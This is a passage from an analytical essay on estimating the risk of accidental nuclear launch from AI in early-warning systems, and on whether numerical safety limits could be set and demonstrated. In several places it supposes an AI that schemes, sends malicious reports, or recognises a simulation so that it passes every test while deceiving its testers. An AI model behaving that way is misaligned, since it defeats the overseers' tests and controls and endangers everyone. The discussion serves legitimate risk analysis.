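In one sensitivity test of the false-alarm model, Barrett and colleagues lowered the alarm rates. The risk fell less than proportionally, especially in the base case, because a shorter record of rejected alarms raises the estimated chance that an alarm will be promoted.

The earlier simplified calm-time calculation used 63 serious alarms and a 1 in 65 chance of promotion. With a tenth as many alarms, or about six, the chance of promotion would rise to about 1 in 8, and the estimated launch rate would fall by only 22%.

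Another test looked for the inputs whose uncertainty contributed most to the spread of results. The researchers ranked the model's runs by the value of each input, ranked them again by the result, and measured how well the two rankings matched. Four inputs stood out:

- the decision time available during a missile display conference
- the yearly number of threat assessment conferences
- the chance that an apparent attack comes from land-based missiles rather than submarines
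- the chance that leaders launch when they believe they may be under attack

The relative importance of the inputs varied with the level of tension and with whether leaders could believe an alarm in calm times. The rate of nuclear terrorism is very uncertain but had little effect on the estimate, probably because it is a small term in a sum.

The number of threat assessment conferences affects the estimate much more than scaling down the alarm rate does, probably because the model draws either zero or two such conferences a year. A draw of zero removes nearly all the calm-time risk, while halving a rate that stays above zero changes little.

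These rankings depend on the ranges the researchers chose. The probability of a US-Russian crisis isn't among the four, probably because its range was narrow, with a maximum only three times its most likely value. Yet Barrett and colleagues note that if leaders would believe an alarm only in a crisis, the total risk is roughly proportional to the probability of a crisis. In that case, an analyst who now thought crises were ten times more likely would raise the median estimate from 0.003 a year to about 0.03.

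Barrett and colleagues also tested a proposal by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, to take missiles off alert part of the time without letting the other side know when. They assumed that a false alarm could not lead a country to launch while its missiles were off alert. The median risk fell from 0.009 a year to 0.005 if both countries did this half the time, and to 0.007 if only one did. If leaders would believe alarms only in a crisis, the median fell from 0.003 to 0.001 when both countries took part and to 0.002 when one did. Allowing for rounding, the risk fell roughly in proportion to the time on alert.

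The proposal reduces risk roughly in proportion because it blocks the final step, which every false alarm has to pass. It would work equally well against false alarms from an AI, whether caused by malfunction or malice. But the benefit depends on secrecy, and Barrett and colleagues recommend continually testing whether the other side could detect the change.

### The prior on a leader's decision

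The chance that a leader launches is the hardest of the four influential inputs to estimate, because there is at most one relevant case. The table shows the mean probability of a launch after different numbers of occasions when a leader could have launched but did not. The Jeffreys prior gives more initial weight to probabilities near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. The sceptical prior is illustrative and starts as though the analyst had already seen eight occasions without a launch.

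| Occasions without a launch | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/11 |
| 11 | 1/13 | 1/24 | 1/21 |

The choice among the three priors changes the estimate by a factor of almost four when the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident is the only evidence, but by no more than a factor of two when the evidence includes eleven cases.

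It might seem that an analyst could lower the estimated risk by finding ten more cases in which leaders held back. In the simplified calm-time calculation, changing the chance of a launch from 1/3 to 1/13 would lower the rate from about 0.009 a year to 0.002. But ten more alarms that reached leaders would also be ten more alarms that officers had promoted. If 11 of the 63 serious alarms had gone that far, the mean chance of promotion under the uniform prior would be 12/65, and the launch rate would be

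1.7 × 12/65 × 1/13 ≈ 0.024

This is nearly three times the original figure. Many near misses are evidence that leaders are restrained, but also that the earlier safeguards are weak, so anyone who changes the number of cases at one step has to change it at the other.

### When the structure is wrong

All these tests change the numbers but keep the diagram fixed. The NRC separates uncertainty about input values from uncertainty about how to model the system and about what the model omits. It also distinguishes all three from chance, which more knowledge can't remove. Even if analysts knew the rate was exactly 1% a year, they couldn't predict the year in which war would occur.

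Giving each input a range covers only uncertainty about the inputs' values. If a fault tree lacks a branch, even 10,000 runs will not account for it, and the interval may be misleadingly narrow.

Some omissions are easy to identify. Baum and colleagues list 14 routes to nuclear war. Ten of them don't begin with a false alarm, and an AI used in intelligence or targeting could affect several of those ten. The NRC accepts a deliberately pessimistic calculation for known omissions like these, because a cause that is negligible even on pessimistic assumptions can be left out.

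Unknown omissions are harder to account for. Barrett and colleagues mention two nuclear mishaps that few analysts would have put in a diagram beforehand. In 2007 a US aircraft flew with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody had meant to load, and in October 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the main limitation of risk analysis for advanced AI. Analysts can't assign a probability to an event that nobody has described, and they tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophe while a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 survey, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from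 an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

The method would suit nuclear warning because people who know the procedures could imagine failures that a modeller would not think of. But underwriters have no claims data on nuclear war, so their probabilities would still be judgments. Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model showing that imagining new events can improve on relying only on observed ones, though the model gives no way to determine how many events remain unimagined.

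Whether safeguards can fail together is another structural question, and it can change the estimate more than any reasonable disagreement about a single check. The shared fault described earlier multiplied the malfunction estimate by about 41. An analyst who isn't sure whether such a fault exists could take a weighted average of the estimates with and without it. With an illustrative 80% weight on independent checks and 20% on the shared fault, the average is about 0.00022 launches a year, nine times the estimate for independent checks. The shared-fault estimate accounts for 91% of that average, and would account for half if its weight were only 2.4%.

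A weighted average can hide how much the estimate differs between model structures, so analysts should also report the result for each structure, as Barrett and colleagues did for their two assumptions about calm times.

### Crises change many inputs at once

Testing inputs one at a time also leaves out the effect of a crisis, which could raise several inputs at once. Suppose, for illustration, that in a crisis the AI's false alerts become ten times as frequent, each of two checks misses 40% of them instead of 5%, and the chance of a launch rises from 1% to 20%. An hour of crisis is then 10 × 8 × 8 × 20, or 12,800, times as dangerous as a calm hour.

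Barrett and colleagues' inputs imply about 14 hours of crisis in an average year. Those hours would add about 0.0005 launches a year, 20 times as many as all the calm hours. Averaging each input over the whole year before multiplying would give 0.000027 launches a year, which would leave out nearly all of the risk.

At least one input, decision time, improves in a crisis. Leaders have more time if they act on one kind of sensor instead of waiting for two, although their evidence is weaker. In the supplement by Barrett and colleagues, the most likely decision time for an apparent attack by land-based missiles rises from 11 minutes to 16 in Russia and from about 15 to 20 in the United States.

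Dividing time into calm and crisis is a simplification. American forces went on raised alert during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 and again on 11 September 2001, and Soviet forces did so during the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the 1973 alert was as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, but think it was arguably riskier than normal peacetime. A model with only two levels of tension has to count such periods as either calm or crisis.

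### Operators adapt

People may also change their behaviour in response to the AI, so an improvement in one input can make another worse. If r is the rate of false alerts and the operators' miss rate rises in proportion to r^(−k) as r falls, then

risk ∝ r × r^(−k) = r^(1−k)

If k is 0, operators stay equally alert as false alerts become rarer, and the risk falls in proportion. With an illustrative k of 0.5, making false alerts 100 times rarer would raise the share that operators miss from 5% to 50%, so the risk would fall only tenfold. If k is 1, better software would not reduce the risk until operators were missing every false alert. Nobody has measured k for nuclear warning staff.

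### Which conclusions hold up, and what to measure next

No single annual rate holds across these changes. Whether malfunction is a greater danger than malice depends on a disposition probability that nobody can measure, so no general claim either way holds. Even the comparison with ordinary false alarms is uncertain. The illustrative shared fault adds 0.001 launches a year, which is small compared with Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.009 but five times the lower end of their interval.

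The importance of shared faults depends less on the inputs. In the illustrative shared-fault case, malfunction is the larger cause in every row of the table, even when the AI has a 10% chance of a harmful disposition. Crises also account for a large share of the risk under a wide range of assumptions, including both versions of the false-alarm model. Longer decision times or lower alert levels should help whatever the source of the alarm, unless the other side responds in a way that cancels the gain.

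In the five-factor example, learning the exact value of one factor would still leave an interval of 100 times either way, down from 172 times. The most useful measurement would therefore cover several steps at once.

The best input to measure is the chance that a false alert from an AI gets past every check and reaches a leader. Governments could measure this by inserting false AI reports into realistic exercises with trained warning staff and working backup systems. The result would replace the separate miss rates and account for any dependence between them. In the illustrative examples, this chance is 0.25% with independent checks and 10.2% with the shared fault. If none of 300 false alerts got past every check, the 95% upper bound would be 1%, and the high estimate would fall from 41 times the low estimate to four times.

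The exercises would need to include simulated crises, and they could still miss a fault that nobody had thought to test for. Staff who suspected an exercise might also be more sceptical or less careful than usual.

Newer alarm records from NORAD would be easier to obtain, but a simple count of alarms would add little. If the records showed that serious alarms had continued at the old rate until 2026 and that officers had never escalated one to a missile attack conference, the simplified calm-time estimate would fall by only about a quarter. It would be more useful to know how officers resolved each alarm, how long they took and which evidence changed their minds, particularly for alarms that lasted longer than a leader would have had to decide.

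## Can these estimates support a safety limit?

Regulators set numerical limits on the risk from reactors and aircraft, and Saltini and Pan want nuclear-armed states to do the same for their command systems. States would first agree on a general goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. They would then turn this into a measurable objective, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. If a state's total risk from all initial failures exceeded the limit, it would have to remove some uses of AI or strengthen its safeguards. Saltini and Pan suggest that the United States and China start, then bring in the other permanent members of the UN Security Council.

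The figure is only an example, but it is far below the estimates of present risk described earlier. The median launch rate in the 2013 false-alarm model, 0.009 a year, is 90,000 times as high. Superforecasters' estimate of the rate of inadvertent detonations is about 2,000 times as high.

The goal and the limit can therefore conflict. In the earlier illustration, an AI that cut the existing risk by 10% and added 0.000025 a year through its own false alerts lowered the total risk. It would meet the goal, but the risk it added would be 250 times the limit. If the limit covers every cause of accidental launch, as Saltini and Pan's wording suggests, a state might exceed it without using any AI. If it covers only the risk that AI adds, it could rule out an AI that makes war less likely. An agreement would have to specify which risks the limit covers and whether each state gets its own limit. Nine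 states at the limit would together have a risk of about 1 in 1.1 million a year.

### The reactor benchmark

Saltini and Pan base their approach on that of the NRC, which regulates American nuclear power plants. The NRC at first required particular safety features, such as backup systems, without considering how likely each kind of accident was. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, it did more research on calculating those probabilities. By 1986 it had set a benchmark that the mean frequency of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan's example limit for accidental launch is ten times stricter.

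Other industrial limits vary widely. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites a limit of once in 10,000 years for damage to a reactor's core, which is less serious than a large release. It also describes an international electronics standard that classes failures as "incredible" if they are less likely than 1 in 10,000,000 a year, the same figure as Saltini and Pan's.

The NRC illustrates this kind of rule with skydiving. A regulator could require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let the manufacturer choose between a ripcord and an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think nuclear command needs the same flexibility, because states will use AI in different ways and the technology will change faster than detailed rules can.

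Saltini and Pan also argue against relying on a rule that a human must stay in the loop, because such a rule requires a safeguard without specifying how well it must work. An officer can satisfy the rule either by checking each AI report against the raw data or by simply accepting every report. They think the rule gives states a false sense of security, since a state could follow it while its risk of accidental launch rose.

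A standard based on an outcome is better only if somebody can measure that outcome. Saltini and Pan accept that this isn't always possible. For that reason, reactor regulators kept some fixed requirements and still insist on layers of backup systems. A state could likewise adopt a numerical limit and keep its rule about human control.

### Dividing the limit among causes

To tell engineers how reliable each part must be, analysts divide the overall limit among the possible causes of catastrophe and work backwards from each share.

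*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example about RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. (Stephen Barrett, the lead author, is not the Barrett of the false-alarm model.) RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write some of its software. Its target is a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one injury or a loss above $10 million.

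| Cause of harm | Share of the target, over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| AI scheming | 1 in 40,000 |

Scheming here means the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim the company did not intend. Scheming's share is equivalent to about 1 in 10,000 a year.

These figures are targets, and the paper doesn't claim that the agent meets them. It lists the missing derivation of the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open flaw, and marks the evidence for the company's checks on the agent's code "to be gathered". During the exercise, its authors changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on its controls.

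The division also leaves no share for the agent's direct actions on company systems. Scheming could cause harm through those actions or through the robots' software, but the paper assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to the software route. The shares add up to the overall limit only if they cover every way an accident could happen.

The same method can turn Saltini and Pan's limit into a tolerable frequency of malicious behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the limit goes to malicious behaviour by an AI, or 1 in 40 million a year. The tolerable rate is that share divided by the chance that a malicious report leads to a launch:

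tolerable rate = share of limit / (chance of passing the checks × chance of launch)

All the values in this table are illustrative.

| Chance of passing the checks | Chance of launch after that | Tolerable malicious reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | One in 40,000 years |
| 50% | 1% | One in 200,000 years |
| 50% | 1/3 | One in 6.7 million years |

In the middle row, if a harmful AI had a 50% chance of acting each year, the chance that the AI was harmful would have to be at most 1 in 100,000. The combined estimate in the previous section used 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times too high.

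Malfunctions could be allotted another quarter of the limit. The AI could then produce at most one serious false alert every 1,000 years with the two independent checks from the earlier malfunction example, or one every 41,000 years with the shared fault. By comparison, the American counts averaged nearly one threat assessment conference a year.

The shares don't have to be equal. If malfunctions were easier to prevent than deception, a government could give deception a larger share. But the shares are policy choices, so a small share for deception isn't evidence that deception is rare.

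### Could a state show that it complies?

An operating record alone could not show compliance. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000,000 a year would take about 30 million years of operation without an accidental launch. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states had run similar warning systems for 60 years each, their combined record would only show that the risk was below about 1 in 180 a year.

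Software engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied it at NASA and mentioned arming nuclear warheads as one possible use of such software. One of their examples is a flight-control program whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 1 in a billion. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Saltini and Pan's limit is about nine times stricter per hour.

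Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data on six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

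A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence has to be rebuilt after each repair. The problem is worse for AI, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the fault being fixed. RobotCorp's plan requires new tests whenever the AI model changes. A warning centre that updated its AI every year would never build a long record with any version.

Strict limits can still be meaningful despite these results, because a government can have good reason to want a level of safety that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

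### Evidence from the parts

One reply is that nobody needs to test the whole system to 1 in 10,000,000. An AI that produces one serious false alert in 1,000 years is near the edge of the range that Butler and Finelli consider testable, and separate checks could provide the rest of the safety. NASA's engineers accept this reasoning for physical breakdowns, because one can reasonably assume that computers with separate power supplies and enough shielding break down independently.

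Butler and Finelli reject the same assumption for software, because separate teams can make the same mistakes. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

Testing could reveal a shared fault, but it couldn't show that two checks are as independent as required. Suppose each check fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in several billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

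Diverse safeguards are therefore most convincing when they work on different physical principles, as satellites and radars do.

### Simulation

Butler and Finelli acknowledge that very slow systems are an exception to their argument, because simulation can compress centuries of operation into a short test. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for one failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli exclude such systems because most real-time software has to respond many times a second.

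A warning AI might assess events slowly enough for testing to support a safety limit. Suppose it assesses 100,000 events a year and each simulated event takes a tenth of a second. To show that it produces no more than one serious false alert in 1,000 years, testers would need 300 million simulated events without one, which would take one computer about a year. To show no more than one malicious report in 200,000 years, they would need 60 billion events without one, which a thousand computers could run in about ten weeks.

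Computing power is therefore a smaller obstacle than making the tests realistic. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict reliability in service only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the real ones. Suppose the simulator leaves out a type of event that makes up 1 in 10,000 real events, and the AI mistakes 1% of these for attacks. The AI would produce 100 times the tolerable number of false alerts, however many simulated events it had passed. A deceptive AI that recognised the simulation could also pass all 60 billion tests.

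### Formal argument

Engineers can sometimes prove that software meets its specification instead of testing it. *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform* (Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito, 1991) recommends building critical systems only from techniques that can be described completely in mathematics, even where more powerful ones exist. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler) similarly advises against designs whose reliability depends directly on quantities that designers cannot measure.

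Large AI models don't meet that standard. Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety for the most advanced systems. Researchers can prove that some models will give the same output after a small change in the input, but that doesn't show that the output is right.

A government could instead put a simpler program around the AI and prove that this program works as specified. For example, it could block any automatic alert that had no matching radar track in the raw data. Engineers could verify it without understanding the AI. The paper on RobotCorp proposes a similar safeguard, physical limits on the robot's movements that its software cannot override. The alert-blocking program could not stop an officer from reading the AI's report and raising the alarm by telephone. It could also delay a correct warning, so a government worried about a surprise attack might not accept it.

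Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the strictest requirements. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still thought it impossible to demonstrate very high reliability before software entered service. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international standard for safety-related electronics recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level but also states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

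### Risk models for AI in 2026

Newer methods haven't removed these limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists and found no agreement on what counts as the state of the art. It covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and some loss-of-control risks, but not nuclear command.

Its most relevant finding is that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, because analysts model only some of the ways harm could occur. Lower bounds can help a government compare safeguards or find the weakest step, but showing that a system meets a safety limit requires an upper bound. An estimate of 1 in 20 million a year would appear to meet Saltini and Pan's limit, but the actual probability would exceed that limit if the estimate left out half a dozen equally likely causes.

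Most models also treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. Five inputs have 10 possible pairwise links and ten inputs have 45, and there is little evidence for estimating each one. No one can check the models against the catastrophes they are meant to predict, because none has happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models and comparing the results. Even if the models give different estimates of the total risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them.

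### Should governments adopt a number anyway?

Critics can object that outsiders could not check a state's calculation, because no state will publish the weaknesses of its warning system. To address this problem in the field of AI misuse, Jackson and colleagues propose sharing different amounts of detail with different audiences. A nuclear state could publish the structure of its event tree and show the failure rates only to a cleared body that hadn't helped to design the system. Outside experts could then look for missing causes, although they would have to trust the cleared body about the total probability.

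Rivals have even less reason to trust each other's figures, since a government could report whatever number it liked. Saltini and Pan reply that promises of human control are just as hard to verify, but that doesn't make a numerical limit enforceable. A better reason to expect some compliance is that every state has an interest in not starting a nuclear war by mistake, though this competes with other interests. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because designers also have to protect them from the enemy.

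False precision is a more serious objection. An analyst under pressure could lower the estimate by adding safeguards to the calculation. Seven safeguards that each fail 10% of the time give a result of 1 in 10,000,000 if they are assumed to be independent. The NRC's benchmark uses the mean, so a state could also claim to comply by reporting a much lower median while its mean risk was far above the limit.

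Defenders of the calculation can answer that it is useful even if the total is unreliable, because officials must identify each safeguard and justify its failure rate. Saltini and Pan concede that states may find it "infeasible to confidently quantify the risks", or may conclude that even the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

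Given this concession, the effect of a limit depends on who has the burden of proof. Wasil and colleagues argue that the developers of high-risk AI should have to show that its risks are below limits set by a regulator. Under that rule, a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 would work as a ban, because present methods cannot show that the risk is that low and the government would have to leave the AI out. If critics had to prove that the AI exceeded the limit, they would face the same uncertainty, so the government could install it and the limit would have almost no effect.

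A limit might also legitimise AI in nuclear command, because an official threshold implies that some uses are acceptable, and a favourable calculation could help a military programme win approval. Treaties on chemical and biological weapons prohibit the weapons instead of setting a tolerable level of risk. Saltini and Pan reply that excluding certain kinds of AI doesn't guarantee a low risk of accidental launch, and that their limit would require states to remove AI that was too dangerous. Their reply is convincing only if the burden of proof is on the state to show that the AI is safe before installing it.

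A government could also set weaker limits on steps that it can test. Suppose an AI runs for three years at ten sites watching different regions, without anyone acting on its reports, and raises no serious false alert. Its rate of such alerts is then probably below one per decade at each site. Suppose also that exercises like those proposed in the previous section indicate that a false alert has less than a 1% chance of getting past every check. If the chance of launch after that were 1%, the risk per site would be at most about 1 in 100,000 a year, still 100 times Saltini and Pan's limit. If the chance of launch were 1/3, the risk could be as high as 1 in 3,000 a year. Exercises cannot establish the chance of launch, because they cannot measure what a leader would do in a real crisis.
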